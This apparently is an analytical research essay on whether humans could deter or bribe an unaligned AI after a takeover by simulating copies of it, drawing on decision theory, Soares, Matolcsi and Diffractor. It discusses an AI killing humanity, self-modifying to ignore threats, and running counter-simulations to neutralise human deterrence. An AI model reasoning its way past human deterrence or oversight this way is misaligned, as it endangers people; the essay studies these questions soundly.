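The numerical example shows how much deterrence depends on committed punishers. Suppose that for every copy that kills its simulated humans, the victorious humans make the AI worse off by 2 real planets. An AI whose policy is to give in spares both real and simulated humans. Its copies lose nothing by this, but the real AI gives up a planet if humans lose, which happens with probability 0.9, so the policy loses it 0.9 planets in expectation. The expected loss is the same even if nobody would ever have run a simulation, because the real AI can't tell.

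An AI whose policy is to refuse loses nothing if the humans punish only when they expect punishment to work. If they are committed punishers, the AI has a 0.1 chance of losing 9 × 2 = 18 planets, an expected loss of 1.8 planets.

| The AI's policy | Humans punish only if they expect it to work | Humans are committed punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1.8 |

Let *s* be the chance that victorious humans would be committed punishers. Refusing loses the AI an expected 1.8*s* planets and gains it 0.9, so it refuses if *s* is below 0.5. Sparing the humans came out 0.9 planets ahead in the earlier ex ante calculation because that calculation took the simulators' plans as fixed, which amounts to setting *s* to 1.

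Soares's point about inviting others adds a cost to giving in. If a reputation for giving in would lose the AI a further *m* planets to other extortion, on average, then it refuses whenever *s* is below

(0.9 + *m*) / 1.8.

When *m* is 0.45, the threshold is 0.75. When *m* is 0.9 or more, refusing is better for every *s* below 1. For an AI that expects to control a billion planets, *m* reaches 0.9 if giving in adds only a one-in-a-billion chance of losing nine tenths of them.

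The humans could lower the threshold by threatening a heavier penalty. With a penalty of 20 planets per copy, the AI loses 18*s* by refusing, and if *m* is zero it refuses only when *s* is below 0.05. But if the AI gives in more readily to heavier penalties, everyone else also has a reason to threaten them, so *m* would probably rise.

The example also shows when an exception for committed punishers would backfire. Suppose *s* is 0.3 and *m* is zero, so that the AI loses 0.54 planets by refusing everyone. It considers giving in only if it sees proof that the humans are committed. An updateless agent can do this, because its policy can depend on what it sees. If only humans who were already committed can supply the proof, the AI should make the exception, because it then loses only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 planets.

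But once the AI has this policy, humans who were not committed can gain by binding themselves and supplying the same proof. If all of them do, the AI gives in to everyone and loses 0.9 planets. Making the exception is worse than refusing everyone once the chance of meeting a proven punisher is above 0.6, which happens if about 43% of the uncommitted humans bind themselves. The AI should then refuse even when it has conclusive proof that the humans will punish it.

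### Whom does the AI expect to meet?

An updateless agent might therefore refuse or give in, depending on *s* and *m*, and the decision theory doesn't supply either number. Soares concedes that an LDT agent would give in to a committed punisher if no other agent it could plausibly meet would respond by disabling its own judgement.

Soares makes the same concession about the rock. He says an LDT agent would cooperate with the rock if a tenth of the players it might meet were rocks and the rest cooperated only with agents who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 on average. An agent that betrays the rocks gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, because the other players retaliate.

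Soares doesn't think the actual world is like that. He expects that most agents, weighted by the wealth they control, exploit those who give in to threats and deal fairly with those who don't. He calls this a "pretty-strong guess", and it can't be much more than a guess, because nobody has observed these agents. Matolcsi, who disagrees with Soares about simulations in general, says only that Soares might be right that a smart AI would refuse threats.

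There are two reasons to doubt that *m* is as large as Soares needs. The first is that the AI may be able to tell its deterrers apart. Soares grants that a superintelligence could distinguish humans who really are mad enough to punish it from aliens who have disabled their own judgement to exploit it, but he replies that it would use the same intelligence to outwit the humans. That is a good reply when the humans face a live AI, but a much weaker one when they are in another history and meet the AI only as a copy that they run themselves, with a friendly superintelligence to help them. If the AI can tell the two groups apart, it can give in to the humans and refuse the aliens. Giving in then attracts little further extortion, and the threshold falls back towards 0.5.

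The other reason is that the universe might contain other committed punishers as well as other extortionists. If the AI would lose *k* planets to those punishers by having a reputation for refusing, the threshold becomes (0.9 + *m* − *k*)/1.8, and the two effects cancel out when *k* equals *m*. Soares's guess about other agents implies that *m* is larger than *k*, and he regards carrying out a threat that didn't work as a poor use of resources. Agents who reason carefully about strategy may well agree, but humans often take revenge when they gain nothing by it, and other evolved species might too.

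### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

A policy of refusal will sometimes do badly in a particular case, and critics of functional decision theory (FDT) think this shows that the theory is flawed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't change that.

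FDT's recommendation depends on how accurate the blackmailer's predictions are. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. Paying costs $1, and refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better only if *e* is less than one in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.9% of the time, refusing costs $1,000 on average, and someone choosing a policy in advance would pay. The fraction *e* corresponds to *s* in the planets example, since both measure how often a refuser is punished anyway.

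This makes FDT's advice seem less reckless, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the blackmailer's error rate is one in ten million, refusing is the better policy in advance, but it still occasionally ruins someone who could have escaped by paying a dollar. An AI that refuses despite conclusive proof is in a similar position.

One of the FDT defenders who commented on Schwarz's post argues that if the blackmailer were infallible, an FDT agent could never face blackmail, so it makes no sense to ask how badly it would do. The commenter adds that if the blackmailer is fallible, FDT still does better overall, because the cases where it does worse are rarer than those where it does better. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He prefers to ask which theory gets better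 results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and by that test the agent who pays does better. He accepts that he can't prove his test is the right one, and that neither side can establish its verdict on his original objection from premises the other would accept.

Another reply, which a commenter quotes from a discussion elsewhere, is that the person facing blackmail might not be real. To predict whether someone will pay, a blackmailer has to consider how they would react, so "you" might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. If you would refuse, you probably are, since real refusers rarely face blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. A human can reasonably say that, but an AI that has just taken over might not be able to, because a deterrer could run a copy of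 it to find out whether it would give in. The reply therefore works better for the AI than for the blackmailed human, but it still doesn't explain why an agent that knows it is real should care what happens to its hypothetical counterparts.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better on average. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable, so under FDT he should have children. Schwarz sees no sense, even a statistical one, in which FDT agents do better here, since they have children and are miserable, while CDT agents remain childless and are not.

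Schwarz's more technical complaint affects the size of *m*. An FDT agent that considers a different output of its decision procedure has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and Schwarz says there is no good account of how to do that. If an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, it isn't clear whether it should hold fixed FDT's answers to other problems. For the victorious AI, the question is whether giving in to the humans would mean giving in to everybody. If it would, *m* is large and the AI should refuse, but if the AI can suppose that it gives in to the humans alone, *m* may be close to zero. The size of *m* therefore depends partly on an unsolved problem in the theory, as well as on which agents exist.

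Schwarz suggests that evolution, or an engineer, could make an agent refuse blackmail by changing its values rather than its decision theory. For example, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse. Nelson's deterrence-proof AI, which has a goal of never being manipulated, is similar. An AI might refuse to give in to punishment because of such values alone, and showing that updatelessness is a mistake would not make it easier to deter.

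### When both sides commit

Soares's argument assumes that deterrers will notice if the AI's policy is to refuse, and will then leave it alone. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) questions this kind of assumption for advanced AIs that bargain with one another. It considers the common suggestion that an AI should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. That works if the other side chooses its best response to the commitment. But the AI is not responding to what the other side does, in order to avoid exploitation, and the other side may reason in the same way, expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so make one.

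Two updateless agents in this position are basically playing Chicken, as DiGiovanni puts it. In that game, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Neither agent lets its choice depend on what the other has chosen, because that would weaken its bargaining position. Each therefore has to decide from its prior beliefs about the other, and those priors may differ.

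In the planets example, the AI swerves by giving in, and the humans swerve by punishing only if they expect it to work. Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the humans are committed, and refuses. The humans initially think the AI will probably give in to a committed punisher, and commit to punishing refusal. If the humans win, they run nine simulations, the copies kill their simulated humans, and the AI loses 18 planets. The humans have spent resources on punishing it and saved nobody in the history where they lost. Each side chose the policy that looked best in advance, and both end up worse off than if either had swerved.

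Sharing a decision theory would not prevent this. DiGiovanni points out that two agents who both aim to follow the same theory may still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other, so neither can assume that its own choice determines the other's. He thinks aggressive demands are generally riskier than fair ones and expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he argues that being updateless doesn't guarantee that they will.

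This weakens the claim that a refuser will be left alone, but it doesn't make the AI much easier to deter. The AI would give in only if it thought it likely enough that the humans were committed before the collision. If it refused, the punishment would fall on copies in a history where humans had won anyway.

### Why care about a history that didn't happen?

Everything so far assumes that the AI evaluates its policies from a point before it knew who had won. By the time it has to decide, it may have excellent evidence that it is in base reality and that humans lost. An updateless agent still gives weight to the history in which humans won, and it isn't obvious why it should.

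The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates on the result sees only a loss of $100. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the agent's decision as affecting both the heads world and the tails world, and learning that it is in the tails world makes no difference.

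Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, discussed the reasons for being updateless with DiGiovanni in the comments on DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Dai first argued on practical grounds that an agent has reason to modify itself to be updateless, because it can often foresee that its future self will learn things and then act against its present preferences. It may not want to fix its future actions in detail instead, because its future self will be better at working out what to do. If most agents modify themselves this way, nearly all the agents that ever exist will be descended from ones that stopped updating long ago, and Dai found it strange that updating should be correct if almost nobody does it.

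DiGiovanni agreed that an agent should often bind itself in this way, but only relative to the beliefs it has at the time. His reason for not updating is that he expects the policy to help him in the future, which gives him no reason to disregard what he already knows. Other agents may have predecessors who bound them to earlier beliefs, but he doesn't, so what is best for them may not be best for him. He wrote, "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds", meaning worlds he knows aren't real.

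Dai then asked why the date of the decision should matter so much. Suppose he resolves now to become updateless later, from the standpoint of his present beliefs. When the day comes, he might reflect that his 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about updatelessness, and only by accident didn't. Why not act as if he had? DiGiovanni replied that this might have been a mistake from a hypothetical predecessor's perspective, but not from his own.

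DiGiovanni's argument seems stronger when the agent has never bound itself. The practical argument shows that it is worth becoming updateless before learning something, but it is hard to conclude from this that an agent should act as though it had become updateless earlier than it did. Dai did not claim to have established that conclusion. He said he didn't know what philosophy would ultimately recommend about becoming updateless, or about which prior beliefs to return to, and he no longer fully endorses the theory he proposed. In another discussion with DiGiovanni, he explained that he had thought of an agent as an algorithm because that seemed the only way to make its decisions well defined. An AI that knows its own source code can ask what would follow logically if that code produced a given output. Dai doesn't know how to apply the theory to humans, who don't know their own source code,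 and this makes him somewhat suspicious of the whole approach.

The victorious AI's prior beliefs matter more than the arguments about threats. If it becomes updateless only after proving to itself that it is in base reality, it gives no weight to the history in which humans won. It then loses 1 planet by giving in and nothing by refusing, however committed the punishers are, so it kills the humans for the same reason a CDT agent would. If it became updateless earlier, when it still gave humans a 0.1 chance of winning, it refuses when *s* is below 0.5, leaving aside other extortion. If its prior dates from even earlier, when the two sides looked evenly matched, it expects to lose 0.5 planets by giving in and 0.5 × 18 × *s* = 9*s* by refusing, so it refuses only if *s* is below about 0.06.

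## Is punishing simulated copies a threat that a rational agent should ignore?

An AI that refuses threats must still accept ordinary bargains, or it will miss gains that a less suspicious agent would get. It therefore needs a way to tell threats from offers. The argument for refusing threats applies to the punishment of simulated copies only if that punishment counts as a threat.

In a 2010 online discussion of Nelson's scheme, one participant argued that a rogue AI has an incentive to modify itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats. Anyone who simulates the AI will then see that it has made this change and that threatening it is useless. Another participant replied that deterrence would fail if every AI modified itself to ignore threats from all agents, including ones it considers irrational, and if any simulation run for deterrence counts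 as a threat. They asked why anyone should believe either condition holds, and whether the critic had a concrete definition of "threat".

If an AI modifies itself to ignore threats before looking at the world, it doesn't know who will approach it or what they will want, so it can't rely on a list of people to ignore. It needs a general rule, but a rule that is too broad would also make it ignore rewards. In his blog post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson lists the possibility of an AI that regards deterrence as "coercion" and, as a matter of policy, ignores it or retaliates.

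### Three tests for a threat

Soares defines a threat as a plan to harm a target, at some loss to the threatener, in order to change what the target does. The loss matters because refusing to yield does not discourage someone who benefits from the harm itself.

Under an influence test, whether something is a threat depends on what the deterrer would do if nothing could change the target's choice. A storm blows whether or not anyone takes shelter, so taking shelter isn't giving in to a threat. A robber, though, would have no reason to pull a gun on someone he couldn't influence. But a baker with no hope of payment wouldn't hand over bread either, and selling bread is not a threat. The test should therefore compare how the target fares if it refuses with how it would have fared if the deterrer had no hope of influencing it. A customer who won't pay goes without bread, as he would have anyway,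 but someone who defies the robber gets shot, which otherwise wouldn't have happened.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, makes a similar distinction. Diffractor would pay a lot to stop someone who was about to cast a torture curse through no choice of their own or anyone else's, but that doesn't mean one should pay someone who had other options and chose the curse because people pay to avoid it.

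Philosophers of coercion more often look at what happens to the target, comparing the target's situation with a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused" and traces most of the recent ones to Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, threats and offers have the same logical form, since in both cases someone says they will bring about some consequence if and only if the other person acts in a certain way. Both a robber and a drug company could propose "your money or your life". Threats and offers can be told apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt, whereas a travel agent is making an offer, since people who don't buy a holiday normally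 don't get one.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He gave the example of a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what anyone is owed. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

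Later critics disagreed about the baseline. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard work, asks whether refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. The answer often depends on whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. Harry Frankfurt objected to comparing a proposal with the usual course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, explains his objection with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

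The slave case shows how a deterrer could abuse the expected baseline. Simulators could routinely torture every copy of the AI, then propose to stop for the copies that spare their humans. Compared with what the copies expected, this would be an offer. An AI that gave in to anything it could describe as an offer would reward people for mistreating it first.

### Five ways to treat a copy

The table applies the tests to an AI that cares about its own treatment. For the influence test, the assumption is that humans with no hope of influencing the AI would never have run the copy. The expected baseline is an ordinary simulation in which the copy keeps receiving its usual reward. For the owed baseline, the assumption is that an AI that has killed people isn't owed a high reward or any further running time, but that nobody deserves torture.

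| What the simulators do | Cost test | Influence test | Expected baseline | Owed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a copy that kills | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Give it low reward | Threat | Depends on whether low reward is worse than no copy | Threat | Not a threat |
| Shut it down | Unclear, since stopping a copy saves resources | Not a threat | Threat | Not a threat |
| Withhold a prize | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
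| Create copies that suffer whatever they do | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

Simulated copies that suffer no matter what they do are worse off than under either baseline. This design is cruel, but it is not a threat and is useless as deterrence, because nothing the copies do can prevent the suffering.

Low reward is Soares's own example, and whether it harms the AI depends on how the AI adds up its rewards. Suppose humans have a 0.1 chance of winning and run nine simulations if they do. An AI that rules the world gets a reward of 1, as does a copy that spares its humans, while a copy that kills them gets 0. If the AI refuses to spare anyone, its expected total reward is 0.9 whether or not the humans run the simulations, because the copies that kill add nothing to the total. But the simulations lower its average reward per copy from 1 to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. They are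 therefore a threat to an AI that cares about its average reward, but an offer of extra reward to one that cares about the total.

The disagreement over shutdown is about what would have happened to the copy otherwise. Matolcsi offers a variant of his proposal for AIs that care only about surviving, protecting their reward or finishing some bounded task. The simulators guarantee survival to a copy that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity. A copy that keeps power but binds itself to leave humans alone gets a 50% chance of survival, and one that harms them gets at most 25%. Those lowest odds are a severe penalty for a copy that could have expected to go on running. But without the scheme nobody would have created the copy, and a 25% chance of surviving indefinitely is better than none.

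The AI in the planets example cares only about real planets, and it has none to lose in histories where humans win. To punish it by 2 planets per copy, the humans would have to make some planets worse than empty by its values, perhaps by filling them with something it hates. That is a threat by both the cost test and the influence test. If the humans instead promise every copy a gift of 2 planets and cancel the gift for any copy that kills, the cancellation is a penalty compared with what the copies expected. But the AI gets exactly what it would have got from a plain reward, so an AI that compares outcomes shouldn't care which description the humans use.

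### Extortion or law enforcement?

Extortionists usually demand something that belongs to someone else. Here the humans only want to stay alive, and the AI is about to kill them. If the baseline is what each side is owed, "spare us or be punished" looks more like a law against murder than like a robbery. On Wertheimer's account, a penalty that leaves a killer no worse off than it ought to be isn't a threat. Kant reached a similar conclusion while accepting that the law coerces people and that coercion hinders freedom. He thought coercion was justified as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom when it stopped someone from violating the rights of others.

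One might object that the simulators have no authority over the AI. Locke thought people could resist an officer who exceeded his powers just as they could resist a thief, and these simulators would have created the defendant in order to put it on trial. But they would punish each copy only for its own choice to kill people it believed might be real, which isn't so different from punishing someone for attempted murder.

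The AI might accept all this and still not care. If it values only planets, it gains nothing by giving in to a demand just because the demand is just. The cost and influence tests ignore justice too. They depend only on whether the humans would accept a loss to make the AI worse off, and whether they would do so to change its behaviour. The AI's own aggression isn't a threat on either test. It wants the Earth's matter, so taking it isn't a sacrifice, and it would take it however the humans responded, so it isn't trying to influence them. A purely strategic definition therefore counts the humans' attempt to deter the AI as a threat, but not the AI's plan to kill them.

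The AI would also take a risk by yielding to everyone who sincerely believes they are enforcing a moral rule. Some aliens might think mining asteroids is a crime, and others might think building computers is. An AI that deferred to them all would have to obey whoever had the most demanding rules. This seems to me the strongest reason for an amoral agent to reject the owed baseline, which would require it to accept somebody else's account of what is owed.

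Even so, such an AI could benefit from a narrow version of the rule, under which it gives in only to people who existed before it did and who ask only that it not kill them. Few extortionists would qualify, so yielding to the humans would attract little further extortion. The humans would do better to argue that their demand is small and hard to imitate than that it is just.

The humans might also punish killers because they think killers deserve it. If they would do so even if punishment had never deterred anyone, they are committed punishers, and the punishment isn't a threat under the influence test. Courts are harder to classify. A judge sentences a murderer without asking whether the prospect of prison could have stopped that murderer, but a society may keep its courts largely because they deter crime. A prison sentence isn't a threat by itself, but it may be part of a policy that is.

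In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor discounts extreme threats because people make them only when they expect others to give in. A commenter replies that an updateless agent can choose any policy, including one of carrying out the threat if bargaining fails. A threat that looks empty during the conflict may therefore be part of a policy that was worth adopting beforehand. If an AI judges its own actions as parts of a policy, it has little excuse not to judge the humans' actions the same way.

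### A fair bargain without threats

In a set of posts, Diffractor tries to separate threats from fair bargaining mathematically, starting from the CoCo value, an older solution for games in which the players can pay each other. The players work out what would happen if talks failed and each tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. They then cooperate and split the gains over that outcome evenly. This encourages players to find ways of hurting each other. If one acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the first can demand $500 for not using it.

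In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor proposes a different fallback for when talks fail, in which each side does what is actually best for itself. A player therefore can't gain by pretending that it would rather hurt the other side than help itself. But there are often many such fallbacks, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose between them.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. In a game where Alice can do nothing except pay Bob, Bob's baseline is the $41 he can get by pursuing his own interests. Another of his options would produce more for the two of them together, so Alice pays him just enough to make that option worth $41.01 to him. When both players have real choices, the ROSE value averages the results of each player moving first against an opponent who responds in its own interest.

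This method protects players against one kind of threat. Suppose Alice acquires a button that lowers Bob's payoff by the same amount whatever he does. Pressing it gives him no reason to prefer one option over another, so the bargain doesn't change.

The victorious AI's position is much like Bob's. Left to itself, it kills the humans and keeps the planet. It loses 0.9 planets on average by sparing them, so the humans would have to promise slightly more than 1 planet to each of the nine copies, since 0.1 × 9 × 1 = 0.9. The AI gets full compensation even though the option it gives up is killing everyone, because the ROSE baseline is self-interest, regardless of which side is the aggressor.

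Punishment can still change the result. Diffractor acknowledges that the method isn't immune to conditional threats, in which the harm depends on what the other player does, and a simulation that punishes only killers is one. With a penalty of 2 planets per copy, an AI that kills expects to lose 1.8 planets, which is more than the 0.9 it would lose by sparing the humans. The AI gives in without compensation if the humans move first, but the humans have to compensate it in full if it moves first. Assuming that the humans value being spared at more than 0.9 planets, each side bears 0.45 planets of the cost on average. A heavier penalty wouldn't improve this for the humans, so they would have no reason to devise worse punishments.

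One commenter doubts that anyone should want complete protection against conditional threats. A householder who is prepared to defend his gold makes burglary riskier, and it would be odd to advise burglars to ignore this. The example helps the case for enforcement, but the householder may save his gold by fighting, while humans who punish a copy after they have won save nobody in the history where they lost.

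The ROSE value doesn't settle whether the AI should yield. It assumes both sides know each other's options and payoffs and accept the same bargaining method, but here the two sides never meet. Diffractor has since reported another method that provably deals with conditional threats, but said a lot of work remained.

The two sides might not need to agree on a baseline. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is studying "safe Pareto improvements", changes to bargaining strategies that make every party better off whatever strategies they began with. For instance, the humans and the AI might both treat a harmless token penalty as if it were the real punishment. If a committed punisher then met an AI that refused to yield, nobody would suffer. But either side might already have committed to a strategy that ruled this out.

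### Harming simulated minds

Suppose the humans do intend to use real punishments. Matolcsi opposes threatening copies with eternal torture mainly because he thinks it is wrong. He says people shouldn't set out to make things as bad as possible by another agent's values, even if that agent isn't sentient in the way they care about, and that doing so is worse if the agent is. His claim about non-sentient agents is disputable, because if an AI has no experiences, it is hard to say whom the humans wrong by filling a planet with something it hates. Torturing a copy that can suffer is wrong for the ordinary reason that it causes suffering.

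Nelson allowed for this objection as early as 2007. On the same blog as *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he proposed an "Open Promise" to carry out whichever pledge a future AI judged most useful. The promise excluded anything that people at the time would consider blatantly unethical, such as breaking a rule against inflicting pain on simulated beings. In his 2012 list, he went further and accepted that merely simulating a hostile AI might violate ethical rules about creating intelligence.

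If a threat of torture worked perfectly, nobody would have to torture anyone. But the humans would still have to be willing to do it, or a well-informed AI wouldn't believe them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mitchell Berman and Vinit Haksar hold that a coercive threat to do something immoral is immoral because the act itself would be. On that view, the humans act wrongly by making the threat, even if they never have to carry it out.

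The simulated humans are also a problem, for rewards as well as punishments. A simulation good enough to fool the AI may contain conscious people, and Matolcsi's fallback of using real planets where life has evolved almost certainly would. If the AI's policy is to kill, nine populations of these people are in danger in every history where humans win. The simulators could try to stop each copy just before it wiped out its humans. But Matolcsi warns that a takeover can itself be very violent, and it would kill people before the copy had decided whether to spare the rest.

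## If the AI is offered a reward instead of a punishment, does the objection disappear?

Humans who only reward copies of the AI don't have to convince it that they are willing to torture anyone. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (September 2024), Matolcsi proposes a scheme based entirely on reward. A human civilisation that has aligned its own AI and settled much of the universe spends a small part of its resources simulating societies on the verge of building advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an unaligned AI takes over. It passes the test if it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves the humans alone, and binds itself in the way already described. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. An AI that fails gets no planets,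 but the simulators will normally give it a server to run on.

Matolcsi says he personally would give an AI the 10 planets for leaving humanity alone, with a deduction proportional to the number of people it killed while taking over. An AI that permanently left at least some humans alive and free would still get 2 planets, as would one that killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds in a virtual world, provided the uploads were conscious. He would add another 10 for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He would also reward a capable AI that deliberately chose not to scheme and let its developers align it, because otherwise the offer would give AIs a reason to seize power.

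Matolcsi includes the server because he wants every AI he creates to be better off for having existed. His reasons are partly moral, but he also doesn't want an AI that refuses threats to treat his offer as a threat. Withholding a prize is not a threat by any of the tests described earlier.

### What the reward changes

Refusing to give in to threats may discourage people from threatening an AI. Refusing rewards would discourage people from offering them, and the AI would miss out on the planets it was offered. An AI known for accepting good offers also attracts more of them, so the term *m*, the planets an AI would lose to other extortion by giving in, drops out.

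In the numerical example with nine simulations, suppose the reward is 10 planets per copy and *s* is the chance that victorious humans would pay an AI whose policy is to spare them. The policy earns 0.1 × 9 × 10 × *s* = 9*s* planets on average and loses 0.9, so the AI should adopt it if *s* is above 0.1. A penalty of 10 planets per copy gives the same threshold when *m* is zero, but *s* then includes only humans who are committed to punishing. With a reward, *s* also includes those who would pay only because the AI's policy is to accept. They would still have to keep their word after winning, which is a separate problem.

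The objection from causal reasoning applies to rewards as well as punishments. Either one influences only an AI that thinks it might be a copy or still gives weight to the history in which humans won.

### Why the money has to come from another history

Soares's 2022 argument included a calculation against a different kind of reward. Suppose humans ask the AI for half of everything reachable from Earth. They promise to use part of that half to run a great many copies of the AI, and to reward the copies if they are generous too. If the AI refuses, it keeps everything, or 1 universe-share. If it agrees, it keeps 0.5 and the humans give back perhaps 0.01, for a total of 0.51. An AI that cares about how much of the universe serves its goals will prefer 1 to 0.51, even if it is almost certain that it is one of the copies. Raising the reward doesn't help, because the humans can't return more than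 the AI gave them.

Matolcsi agrees with this calculation. His own offer escapes it because the humans who pay are in histories where they won without any help from the AI, and they own planets that it never had. If *R* is the total they pay, *p* is their chance of winning and *c* is the cost of sparing humans in base reality, the AI gains from the policy whenever

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

*R* can be much larger than *c*. In the example, the humans give up 90 planets to save one, and the policy is worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 planets to the AI.

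Soares at first overlooked how little the humans were asking for. In a comment on the proposal, he imagined that humanity survives in one of every billion branches of a quantum multiverse and runs a trillion copies of the AI there. He said the AI would do better to take its own universe, even if the survivors gave it everything they had. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the AI could take that universe and leave out one planet. Soares accepted that this made the deal worthwhile. He agreed that if humans survive in a fraction 1/*X* of reality and spend 1/*Y* of their resources on the AI's goals, the AI gains from the offer as long as 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than it gives up to preserve the humans. If *X* is a billion and *Y* is a million, that fraction still amounts to tens of millions of stars.

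### Does the number of simulations matter?

The trillion copies play no part in that condition. If the humans run *n* simulations and pay *r* planets to each copy, the policy of sparing them is worth *pnr* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Fix the total payment at *T* = *nr*, and this becomes

*pT* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which doesn't contain *n*. An AI that compares policies and values planets linearly gains just as much if the humans pay one copy 90 planets as if they pay ninety copies one planet each. They could also run no copies at all and pay out on a forecast.

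For this reason, Soares says the simulations add nothing to Matolcsi's proposal. Another commenter, habryka, calls them "mostly a distraction" from a plain trade between histories. Lucius Bushnaq, another AI safety researcher, says a paperclip maximiser with a good decision theory would simply do whatever leads to the most paperclips. Matolcsi wants simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons less well. He answers that spreading the reward over many copies would take almost no resources from the humans, who may need simulations anyway to find out what an AI would do.

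The table tests his answer by dividing 90 planets among different numbers of copies. The first three rows give the AI's expected gain from sparing the humans. The last row is for a cruder reasoner, which sets its credence by thirding and then acts as if the more likely possibility were certain.

| How the AI decides | 1 copy, 90 planets | 9 copies, 10 planets each | 90 copies, 1 planet each |
|---|---|---|---|
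| Ex ante policy | +8.1 | +8.1 | +8.1 |
| CDT with thirding | +8.1 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| CDT with halfing | +8.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Acts on the likelier possibility | Kills | Undecided | Spares |

Matolcsi is right that the number of copies can matter, but more copies don't always help. The crude reasoner spares the humans only if it is probably a copy, so the simulators must run many copies to persuade it. A CDT agent that uses halfing gives a credence of 0.1 to being a copy however many there are, so only the reward per copy affects its decision. If the simulators split a fixed total among too many copies, each reward will be too small to win its cooperation. Simulators who don't know which kind of AI they face would have to run many copies and also reward each one well, which takes more resources than Matolcsi suggests.

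Greenblatt doubts that humans would get much from an AI that can be swayed by how many copies of it someone runs. Anyone else with enough computing power could run copies too, and he expects others to persuade such an AI to give up all its resources. The humans would then have to bargain with whoever ended up with those resources. Matolcsi replies that the AI might think of humans who run simulations before it thinks of any other simulators, and so could spare the humans before it made any worse deals.

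### Can the AI run simulations of its own?

Bushnaq also objects that "two can play this game". After wiping out humanity, the AI could simulate its younger self in worlds where nobody rewards mercy. These simulations could be short and crude, since they only have to fool an AI that has just taken over. If the humans' chance of winning was small, the AI also needs far fewer simulations than they do. For example, if humans have a one-in-a-million chance of winning and would run a billion simulations if they won, the AI can make its younger self 99% sure it isn't in a human simulation by running about 100,000 of its own.

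In the numerical example, the AI needs eight simulations. There are then nine copies in the history where humans win and nine in the history where they lose, counting the original. Halfers and thirders now both assign a credence of 0.1 to being in a human simulation, 0.1 to being in base reality and 0.8 to being in one of the AI's own simulations.

But the AI should still spare the humans. Sparing them in its own simulations gives up no real planets, so those copies don't affect the calculation, and the expected gain is 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 planets. A halfer is even more inclined to spare the humans than before, because it is now less likely to be in reality, the only place where doing so means giving up a planet. Counter-simulations would, merely by existing, change the behaviour of the crude reasoner, which is also the agent most influenced by the humans' simulations.

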